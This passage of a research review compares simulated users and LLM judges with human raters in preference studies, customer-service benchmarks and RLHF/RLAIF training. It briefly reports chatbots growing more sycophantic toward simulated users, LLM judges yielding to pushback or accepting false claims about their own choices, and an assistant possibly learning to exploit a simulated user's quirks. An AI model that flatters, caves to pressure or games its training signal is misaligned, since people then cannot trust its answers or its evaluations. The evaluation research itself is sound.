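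A rater that only counted characters would match people almost as well as the simulated raters did. The fine-tuned versions wrote the longest first replies, and the prompted one wrote the shortest, averaging 262 characters. The four average lengths correlate with the human odds at 0.97. Both calculations use the odds of coming first in place of the popularity scores. The simulated raters may have used better evidence than length, but the correlation can't show whether they did.

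The two fine-tuned versions were harder to compare. The stand-ins that read conversations ranked the pooled version above the personalised one, reversing the human order. This is a small error, since people's rankings didn't reliably separate the two either. But a developer would want a simulation for exactly this kind of close decision, because a large difference can be found with fewer than 530 stand-ins.

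Going by the odds above, participants ranked the personalised version first about a third of the time. Guessing that version every time, without knowing anything about the participants, would therefore have matched about as many of their first choices as the stand-ins that held their own conversations did (32.3%).

### Position, topics and tone

Part of the individual error comes from the order of the conversations. Simulated raters that read conversations ranked the first conversation in their prompt best 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. For those that held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Participants slightly favored the last of the four conversations, ranking it best in 28.6% of trials.

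Because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, this habit acted like random label flips, lowering individual accuracy but leaving the group's ranking mostly intact. Asking each simulated rater several times with different orders and averaging the results should recover some of the lost accuracy, but this requires more model calls.

Stand-ins also drifted towards well-worn policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration, or events that happened after GPT-4o's training ended. Two stand-ins typically had more similar conversations than two people did, and this loss of variety was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing. Stand-ins given the participant's real opening message produced results comparable to those that wrote their own.

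A language model then scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (informal, terse, imperfect) | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating the profile word for word | 1.36 | 3.62 |

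These habits changed the chatbots' replies, which were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated with stand-ins than with people. They also changed how conversations developed. When a person's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the chatbot's next reply scored about 0.15 points higher, and a more flattering reply was followed by a slightly more flattering message. With stand-ins, a more flattering message was followed by a reply that scored 0.08 points lower. Someone who used these stand-ins to check whether flattery builds up over a conversation could miss a feedback loop that occurs with real users.

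Kirk and colleagues describe their design, which puts a profile in a prompt, as common but fairly naive, and say that better simulated users exist. Their results don't rule out a closer match from a newer or specially trained model.

### Customers played by people and by models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. For 165 tasks, they had 451 people play the customer instead, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent.

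The agent solved 63.6% of tasks when working with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that stood in for them, reaching 77.8% with some. The researchers call this an "easy mode". In one task, a man returning an air purifier answered a request for his name and postcode with just "Daiki Johnson 80273", and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same man, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

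To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac16\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})\big).$$

The four D scores cover communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for or express clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each is an average over several countable behaviours, such as the share of messages with a polite word. If the rate of a behaviour is M for the model and H for people, its score is

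$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48%. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers across five bands of task difficulty. MAE is the average gap between the model's and people's survey ratings of the same conversations, with each rating scale converted to 0–1.

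| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Task success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
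| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.0. Fidelity tended to rise with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT series.

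UserLM and HumanLM did badly even though they were trained to behave like people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the role-play instructions. UserLM sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. It was trained on chats with ChatGPT, where users don't have order numbers to look up, so its poor result is weak evidence of how well it imitates chatbot users.

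Asking for more human behaviour didn't help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13% (6% for people) and messages containing a long dash rose from 59% to 73% (1.7% for people). The researchers tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

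### What the index hides

In a single average, a good score can offset a bad one. DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to people in its reactions but was far off in its style, and its style score matters more than its 76.0 average to someone testing an agent on curt customers.

The formula for behaviours also depends on ratios, so small differences in rare behaviours can change the score a lot. In the 50-task comparison, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and GPT-5-mini never did. That difference of less than one percentage point scores 0 out of 100, while the difference between 7% and 6% for uncertainty scores 92.

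The index also compares averages over all customers, which is a bigger problem for anyone simulating disagreement. If 15% of people are polite in every message and the rest never are, a model that makes every customer polite 15% of the time gets a perfect score for politeness, even though it reproduces none of the differences between people. PRISM-X found this kind of gap between group and individual accuracy, and it would not show up in the index.

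The counts come from word lists and text patterns, so a customer who calls a suitcase "useless" adds to the score for accusing language whether or not the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 discard conversations in which the human participants seemed to play their part carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject impatient or sloppy customers, real people differ from the simulators more than the index suggests.

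The human score of 97.4 for ratings seems implausibly high if it compares individual surveys. It implies an average difference of 0.026. On an eight-question survey, a one-step disagreement on one five-point question adds 0.031, so people who had separate conversations would have to give nearly identical answers to every question. The score may compare group averages instead. But even if people matched each other no better on ratings than DeepSeek-V3.1 matched them, the human index would fall only to about 88.8, so the large gap between people and simulators doesn't depend on this score.

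### Ratings after the conversation

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings of conversations with those given by the people who had held them. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by an average of 1.11 steps on a scale of "no", "partially" and "yes", which is more than half the scale. Its overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. It gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the agent had completed the task.

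If a simulated rater inflated every score by the same amount, this would do little harm to its preference labels, just as Ana's generosity doesn't affect which answer she picks. Inflation does harm when it varies from answer to answer. GPT-5.1 overrated human-likeness far more than task success, so it would tend, more often than people do, to favour a fluent agent that failed over a stiff one that succeeded.

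τ-bench also has a programmed rater, which checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. Its verdicts hardly matched the customers'. People considered their task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. This doesn't prove the check wrong, since a customer may leave happy without noticing that the agent changed the wrong booking. Other researchers have also found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and checks. But the programmed rater and the customer were clearly measuring different things.

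### Context effects in language models

Language models also show context effects when they replace people. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a recruiter. In one task, the models chose between a nurse with 3 years' experience of clinical decisions and 6 of patient care, and a nurse with 6 and 3. The researchers then added a decoy with 2 and 5, worse than the first nurse on both counts. Decoys like this made GPT-3.5 choose the similar, better candidate more often in all six occupations, and GPT-4 in five of the six. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. The models also strongly favoured candidates listed in certain positions, so the researchers averaged the results over all six orders of the three candidates.

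This is the attraction effect, in a simple setting where the prompts described each candidate by two qualifications, given as years of experience or as degrees. Other old models behaved less like people. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) offered Flan-T5, a Google model, a choice between a cheap and an expensive product. Adding a decoy that resembled the cheap product raised that product's share by 20 percentage points, but adding one that resembled the expensive product lowered that product's share by 18. This looks more like a shift towards low prices than an attraction effect, because both changes went against the expensive product.

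*Digital twins* are language models set up to answer as particular people, so their answers can be compared directly with those people's. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the people showed an attraction effect but no compromise effect, while their twins showed a reversed compromise effect, tending to avoid the middle option. The twins still predicted the people's choices correctly in 59% of trials with a decoy and 55% of trials with a middle option, compared with 33% by guessing. A simulated rater can therefore predict many of a person's choices and still be affected differently by the set of options.

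Newer models remain sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on choices between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts framed the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others as a routine need. Every model chose the premium version more often under the pleasure framing, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

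People shift in the same direction as the models. Under one theory of human attention, they do so because thinking of jam as a luxury makes them care less about price and more about quality. The researchers could measure both changes in ten of the models, and only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both, close to the 25% expected if each change had gone up or down at random. The models seem to reach the human choice through a different process, so the match may fail on products or framings that nobody has tested. The comparison relies on earlier studies and the theory for how people behave, not on people who answered the same questions.

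Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, gave language-model judges sets of three chatbot answers. When one answer was a near-copy of another, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. The shift was small, enough to turn even odds into about 52 to 48. It was weaker within single prompts, where only two of the four judges showed it clearly, so some of the overall effect may come from differences between prompts rather than from the extra answer.

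*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports larger context effects in Jev, a commercial model for making choices. On a set of banking queries, adding an unrelated option changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of cases. Adding a paraphrase of an existing option changed it in 15% of cases, and in 31% of those where the original choice was close. These were classification tasks with no human comparison, but the results fit the usual pattern that context matters most when the options are nearly tied.

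Some effects appear when a judge compares only two answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) paired answers with the same content, one of which included what looked like a citation. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the citation 85.8% of the time. The Claude and DeepSeek judges in the same test chose it 50.9% and 47.2% of the time, close to an even split, so a test of one language model as a judge can't stand in for a test of another.

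### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu also ran a version of the swapped-choice experiment on 15 LLM judges. Each judge chose between two chatbot answers and explained its choice. Wu then replied as if the judge had chosen the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Judges accepted it more often when their first preference had been weak.

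The judges objected to far more swaps than the fifty people, who had let 91% pass, but the judges had an easier task. They could still see both answers and their own explanation, whereas the people saw only the answer they had rejected. When Wu let the judges give a letter without reasons in the first round, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected nearly every time.

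In another condition, Wu correctly stated the judge's choice, then said that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models and leaves out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement for those two. Its similarity to the human 91% is coincidental, since the people failed to object to a swap that nobody had mentioned, while the judges changed their answer after someone openly disagreed. Wu didn't put people under the same pressure.

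The experiment is mainly relevant when a judge sees other opinions before deciding, for instance in a debate between several models or a conversation with the person whose work it is scoring. It has little bearing on ordinary labelling, where a judge gives its label in one reply and nobody responds. All 15 models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, are now old, and it is unknown how often newer models give in.

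### Biases that people share and biases they don't

The simulated raters in PRISM-X closely matched people on some preferences. Both groups favoured longer conversations by about the same amount, and both rewarded specific answers, firm opinions and sycophancy, with no significant difference between the groups. However, each extra point a chatbot scored for relationship-seeking raised its odds of coming first by 12% with people and did not raise them with simulated raters that held their own conversations.

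In other cases, simulated raters respond in the same direction as people but by the wrong amount. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared 17 models with people in online shopping tasks. A higher customer rating made 14 of the models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. GPT-4o Mini's increase was only 20 points, but that was still over four times the human effect. The models' responses to ratings, prices and persuasive nudges were often 3 to 10 times as large as people's.

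| Influence | People | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|
| Length and sycophancy | Favour both | About the same |
| Relationship-seeking | Favour it slightly | No clear effect |
| Position among four | Slightly favour the last | Strongly favour the first |
| Customer ratings and prices | Respond a little | Same direction, often several times stronger |
| Inferior decoy | More choose the similar, better option | Same in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mixed in other old models |
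| Middle option | No effect in the digital-twin study | Digital twins avoid it |
| Framing as a treat | More choose the premium product | Same direction, with different weights on price and quality |

Comparing simulated labels with human ones reveals biases that people don't share, and developers can balance out some of them, such as position bias. The comparison can't reveal a bias that people and the LLM judge share. If both reward flattery to the same degree, their labels agree and the judge looks accurate. High agreement with human labels is therefore a reason to trust the judge to reproduce the raters' choices, including their mistakes, but not to identify the better answer.

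The table is a limited guide to current models, because its PRISM-X rows describe GPT-4o and the clearest attraction effects come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 show that context still affects newer models' judgments, but they don't measure how well those models predict particular people's preferences. Repeating PRISM-X's comparison with a current model would only require rerunning the simulated raters, because Kirk and colleagues have released the human conversations and rankings.

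## What happens to systems trained on simulated feedback?

A simulated rater that agrees with people more often can still produce a worse system. Suppose that when a request is vague, people prefer an answer that asks a clarifying question 90% of the time. One simulated rater reverses a quarter of people's labels at random. Its labels still favour the clarifying question 70% of the time, so a system trained on them learns to ask. Another simulated rater agrees with people on 97% of all pairs but always rejects the answer that asks. A system trained on its labels stops asking and guesses instead. Measuring agreement therefore can't replace training a system on each kind of feedback and comparing the results.

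### Fifty people against a programmed rater

Metcalf and colleagues made this comparison with a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Each task has a scoring function that awards points at every step. In one arm, an error-free programmed rater computed the labels from these points. In the other, 50 people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. They could also call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the researchers dropped pairs for which "cannot tell" won. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries took part.

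Each robot trained for 500,000 steps. Labels arrived in ten rounds of 100 pairs, the last at step 190,000, so for the remaining 310,000 steps the robot relied on what the preference model had already learned. The researchers measured a robot's performance by dividing its points by those of a reference robot that was at the same stage of training but learned directly from the scoring function.

| Period | Labels from | Standing | Walking | Running |
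|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the first round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

An early score of 0.87 is relative to a reference robot that had also barely started learning, so it doesn't mean that the robot could nearly walk. Human feedback also led only briefly, since the two conditions scored about the same on average over the ten rounds.

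In the first round, people and the program judged the same clips, in which the robot moved roughly at random. Metcalf and colleagues think the human labels worked better because they included ties, which the program never gave. Ties also helped the four-legged robot in B-Pref, perhaps because they keep training from exaggerating small differences.

The researchers attribute the later reversal to people struggling to compare the robot's attempts once it moves well. Two competent walks look much alike, but the program can still pick a winner by adding up the points. For walking, people's labels did match the program's less often in the last two rounds.

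Other results fit this explanation less well. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among many raters, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, but people who can't see a difference should agree less. The standing task had by far the largest gap in performance, even though people's labels matched the program's slightly more often in the late rounds.

Random mistakes are also an unlikely cause. If each person independently chose wrongly a quarter of the time, the majority vote of 50 people would be wrong on fewer than one pair in 5,000. People may instead have shared a standard that differed from the scoring function, for example by preferring a posture that earned fewer points, though the study didn't test this.

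### Similar robots from different labels

In the first round, the human majority and the program gave the same label on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and only 58% for running. Yet the two arms differed least in performance on running and most on walking. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels don't need to agree closely to produce similar policies.

Ties probably explain part of this. The program never labeled a pair a tie, so a human tie could never match its label, even when the two clips were almost equally good. Running is also slow to learn, so the scores of 1.01 and 0.96 compare systems that were all still beginners, and better labels may have had little to improve at that stage.

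The researchers also tested whether it helps to keep only the pairs on which people agree. Using labels from the first round, they trained robots on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and 100 chosen at random.

| Task | Highest agreement | Random | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Running | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

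Randomly selected pairs worked better than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within the normal variation between runs. A likely reason is that people agree most on obvious contrasts, so a preference model trained only on those pairs learns little about close ones. But agreement was so low in this round that only about 30 pairs per task reached a moderate level. The "highest agreement" group therefore contained many disputed pairs, and 27 pairs were in both the highest and lowest groups. Filtering might work better in later rounds, when people agreed more.

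All of these scores come from the function that produced the program's labels. This favours the programmed rater, so the human lead after the first round is more impressive and the program's later lead is less so. One robot that people had trained to walk was running, since both its feet left the ground at once. Viewers might like or dislike that gait, but the study didn't include human comparisons of the finished robots. The final figures show that programmed labels are better at training robots to score well on this function, but they don't show whether those robots move better by human standards.

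The gap still matters to researchers who test algorithms with programmed raters, because a method that reaches 0.96 on standing with programmed labels may reach only 0.61 with human ones. Yet *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses error-free programmed raters for all its main experiments and puts a test with crowd workers' labels in an appendix. The paper suggests that the crowd's labels may mix several preferences, which could be hard for its algorithms to capture.

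### AI labels against human labels for text

The text equivalent is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an LLM judge supplies the preference labels. Liu and colleagues describe it as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B with a model's probability. The later training steps can stay the same, so researchers can train two systems that differ only in their labels.

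Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained systems on simulated feedback for summaries of Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. The judge was the large version of PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time, and the model being trained was a much smaller version. The researchers showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer, so a label could be 60–40 instead of a plain choice. People then evaluated the finished systems.

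| People's verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting system's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting system's | 63% | 64% |
| Answer judged harmless (starting system: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the system trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. Neither figure differed significantly from an even split. Both systems wrote longer texts than the starting system, but they still beat it after an adjustment for length.

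In the harmlessness comparison, people judged only whether each answer was harmless. A system that refused every request would score close to 100%, so the 88% doesn't establish that AI labels produced a better assistant overall.

With the best prompts, the judge matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The summary figure covers only pairs where the human rater was confident. A system trained on the judge's labels can still be as good as one trained on human labels, because human labels contain errors too. If people get 15% of labels wrong and the judge independently gets 10% wrong, they agree on 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% of pairs. The judge would then be more accurate than the people, but would appear to be wrong 22% of the time when scored against their labels.

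Lee and colleagues also used a judge that was no larger than the policy. It matched human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but people still preferred the system trained with it to the starting system 68% of the time. The figure for the large judge was 71%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Small judges had a stronger position bias, and averaging over both orders turns a choice based on position into a label near 50–50. Many of this judge's mismatches may therefore have been weak labels that hardly affected the scores.

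Better labels did help in another test, where the researchers trained two policies that differed only in how closely their AI labels matched human ones. The policy with the closer match won significantly more often, but the researchers warn that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Newer comparisons

PaLM 2 is long out of date, but more recent work doesn't simply favour AI labels. *RLTHF* used DPO to train one system on GPT-4o labels and another on human labels, then measured how often each beat the starting system.

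| Training labels | HH-RLHF conversations | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The two kinds of label were almost equally useful for summaries, as in the 2023 study, but training on GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement on conversations. Label accuracy would not have predicted this difference, since GPT-4o's baseline accuracy against human labels was 74.7% for conversations and 78.8% for summaries.

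Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so we don't know whether people would have agreed with the results. The human labels also seem to have been unusually clean. A preference model matched 91.8% of the HH-RLHF test labels, whereas Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only 63% of the time. The human arm probably used the version of the data in which the researchers had reversed every label that their preference model contradicted. If so, the table compares GPT-4o with corrected human labels, and uncorrected labels might have produced worse results.

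In experiments reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), careful checking by people improved a preference model much more than checking by LLM judges alone. The model initially averaged 71.0 points on a set of benchmarks. Adding preference pairs checked only by LLM judges raised that average by 0.1 points, while adding pairs checked by people raised it by 2.3.

A second experiment varied the information and tools given to human raters. Feedback from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the model by 0.4 points. When raters also received notes written by a language model, including guidelines for judging that pair, the improvement was 1.1 points. It was 3.2 points when raters followed the full procedure, which included using search engines and AI assistants to check facts and code.

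The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance in which pairs the raters received. Quick human labels may therefore have been little better than the LLM judges' labels, and much of the human advantage came from checking. The fully equipped raters made the final decision themselves but could consult language models, so they weren't a purely human alternative to AI feedback.

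These scores measure preference models, and the experiment didn't train chatbots on each kind of label. The researchers note that higher scores on RewardBench, the most common of these benchmarks, don't reliably lead to better results elsewhere. They also suggest that their LLM judges may have been too weak, so a stronger judge could narrow the gap.

### Changing only the simulated user

What an assistant learns from whole conversations also depends on who writes the user's turns. Suh and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the two LLM judges that supplied the reward. This isolates the effect of the user's behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how human labels would compare with an LLM judge's, because every assistant learned from the LLM judges.

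For the main test, 283 people each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult. They chatted with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn, they picked the better reply and the conversation continued from there.

The assistant trained against a role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training may have had no effect. The assistant trained against a user model fitted to real people's messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the starting assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing model.

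The researchers also ran automatic tests on assistants trained against two improved role-players, one that began with real opening messages and one that also had personas. One test was WildBench, which consists of 1,024 conversations from real users. A separate group of LLM judges marked the assistants' replies against a checklist. In another test, each assistant talked to a simulated user that it had not encountered before and that was fitted to later conversations. The judges used in training scored these conversations, and their scores are converted here to a 0–100 scale.

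| Assistant trained against | Score with its own training partner | Score with the unfamiliar user | WildBench wins over the starting assistant | Wins in the human study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real openings | 86.8 | 74.7 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-player, real openings and personas | 83.8 | 76.8 | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fitted user | 82.5 | 82.8 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

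A developer who looked only at the first column of scores would rank the four assistants in exactly the wrong order. Role-players are cooperative, so conversations with them tend to score well whatever the assistant has learned. When all the assistants talked to the same simulated user, the one trained against the fitted user always scored highest or nearly tied for highest, even with the role-players. Its advantage over an assistant trained against a role-player grew in later turns with the fitted user but stayed constant with the role-player.

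Suh and colleagues attribute the role-play assistant's failure to the difference between its training partner and real users, but that is probably not the whole explanation. With the unfamiliar user, LLM judges scored the starting assistant 61.1 and the role-play assistant 73.0, a large improvement even with a realistic partner, whereas people saw no improvement. Participants often described the role-play assistant's replies as thorough but stiff and full of bullet points, a style that LLM judges may rate more highly than people do. The human study also covered only writing tasks, so the choice of task may explain some of the discrepancy.

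### Openings, size and type of task

In the human study, the role-player wrote its own opening messages, while the fitted user's conversations began with real ones, so the study can't separate the effect of realistic openings from that of realistic replies. Both seem to help. On WildBench, the assistant trained with real openings beat the plain role-play assistant 55.2% of the time, and the fitted-user assistant beat the one with real openings 60.0% of the time. WildBench may favor the fitted user, because both draw on the WildChat collection, although the test conversations were held out from WildChat's public release.

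Using a larger model to play the user helped only when the researchers had fitted it to real messages. They trained one assistant against each of the simulated users below and compared each assistant with the starting one on WildBench.

| Model playing the user | Wins over the starting assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-player with personas, Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 61.3% |
| Role-player with personas, Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0% |
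| Role-player with personas, Qwen3, 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Fitted user, 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Fitted user, 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Fitted user, 32 billion | 75.0% |

The differences among the role-players weren't significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluent messages but not more realistic ones, while a larger fitted model learns real users' habits more accurately.

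However, the assistants' results don't closely track how well the fitted models predict real messages. The fitted models' perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, was 4.85 at 7 billion parameters, 4.22 at 14 billion and 4.01 at 32 billion. Most of that improvement came between 7 and 14 billion, but nearly all of the assistants' improvement came between 14 and 32 billion. Part of that jump could also be luck, since only one assistant was trained for each size.

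The benefit of a realistic user depended on the task. On WildBench, the fitted-user assistant satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist than the plain role-play assistant in creative writing and 10.2 points more in editing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding, where success depends mostly on getting the right answer. Since the human study used only writing tasks, its 58.1% probably overstates the gain for a general-purpose assistant.

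A simulated user fitted to real conversations can also become less realistic as the assistant trains. The user learned from conversations with other assistants, and the new one may take the conversation in directions they never did. The assistant could then learn to exploit the simulated user's odd replies. Suh and colleagues propose starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and continuing it for only a few turns. This would limit the errors but might leave too few turns for the assistant to learn that asking a clarifying question early helps later in the conversation.

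### What the comparisons have in common

Each experiment replaced a different part of human feedback, and the finished systems faced different judges.

| Comparison | What differed | Who judged the finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Majority of 50 people or a programmed rater | The programmed rater's scoring function |
| Lee and colleagues | Human or AI labels on pairs of texts | People |
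| *RLTHF* | Human or GPT-4o labels on pairs of texts | An LLM judge |
| Suh and colleagues | Behaviour of the simulated user | People, plus LLM judges in the automatic tests |

These results can't be combined to estimate the effect of replacing people entirely. The equal win rates in the 2023 study are for labels on single texts, so they don't justify using a role-player for whole conversations. The role-player's failure in the human study is also no evidence against using AI labels on pairs of summaries.

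None of the four studies compared training on feedback where both the user and the judge were simulated with training on feedback where people held the conversations and supplied the labels. PRISM-X included the human arm but did not train a model on its simulated stand-ins' conversations and rankings, so we can't tell how much of the pooled model's gain simulated feedback would have produced.

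## When is a cheaper simulated label worth having?

Kirk and colleagues paid the PRISM-X participants £12 an hour, and the experiment took 52 minutes on average, so each person earned about £10.40. The 530 participants gave 67,821 judgements, so each judgement cost roughly 8p before recruitment fees and staff time.

The 8p figure counts every rating, ranking and choice as a judgement, about 32 in each of a participant's four trials. A researcher who needed only the final ranking of the four chatbots would still have to pay for the conversations that come before it, so the ranking would cost about £2.60, or 43p for each of the six pairs it contains.

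For single answers, AlpacaFarm's crowd workers cost 30 cents a label in 2023, while its LLM judges cost about 1.2 cents, a twenty-fifth as much, excluding the free random labels. These prices are three years old, and the cost of an LLM judge varies with the model and the length of the text, so the ratio is only a rough guide. For whole conversations, SimulatorArena's figure is similar, at less than 3% of the human cost.

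### Bias and variance on one scale

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's, and the true rate is near one half. With n human labels on randomly chosen prompts, the expected squared error of the estimate is about 0.25/n. Simulated labels have sampling error too, but they also have a bias b, the difference between how often the simulated rater prefers A and how often people do. With m simulated labels,

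$$\text{expected squared error} \approx b^2 + \frac{0.25}{m}.$$

Collecting more simulated labels reduces the sampling error but not the bias. A bias of 5 percentage points means a squared error of at least 0.0025, the same error that 100 human labels would give. Matching the minimum error takes 625 human labels if the bias is 2 points, and 2,500 if it is 1 point.

The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) that a developer could buy at AlpacaFarm's prices.

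| Budget | Human labels only | Simulated, 5-point bias | Simulated, 2-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 15.8 points | 5.9 points | 3.7 points |
| $30 | 5.0 points | 5.1 points | 2.2 points |
| $300 | 1.6 points | 5.0 points | 2.0 points |

Simulated labels are the better buy on a small budget. Human labels become the better buy at about $29 when compared with the simulated rater that has a 5-point bias, and at about $180 when compared with the one that has a 2-point bias.

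Some biases are much larger. In the τ-bench experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent's success rate was 14 points higher with the most generous simulated customer than with people, and running more simulated conversations would not remove that bias. An estimate from about a dozen human conversations on randomly chosen tasks would have the same expected squared error. The simulated customer might still be good enough for comparing two agents if it inflated both success rates equally.

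An LLM judge's bias often differs between the systems it compares. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that LLM judges tend to avoid extreme categories, which would underrate a very good system and overrate a very bad one. High agreement with people doesn't rule out a large bias either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 90% agreement can be biased by 10 points in either direction, since all its mismatches may favour the same side. If the direction differs between two models, their true scores must be more than 20 points apart to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly.

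They also prove that a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge's own answers serve as the key to 100 true-or-false questions, and 80 of them are right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer, so A matches the key on 95 questions. B, the better model, matches it on only 85 because it corrects more of the judge's mistakes.

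### Correcting many simulated labels with a few human ones

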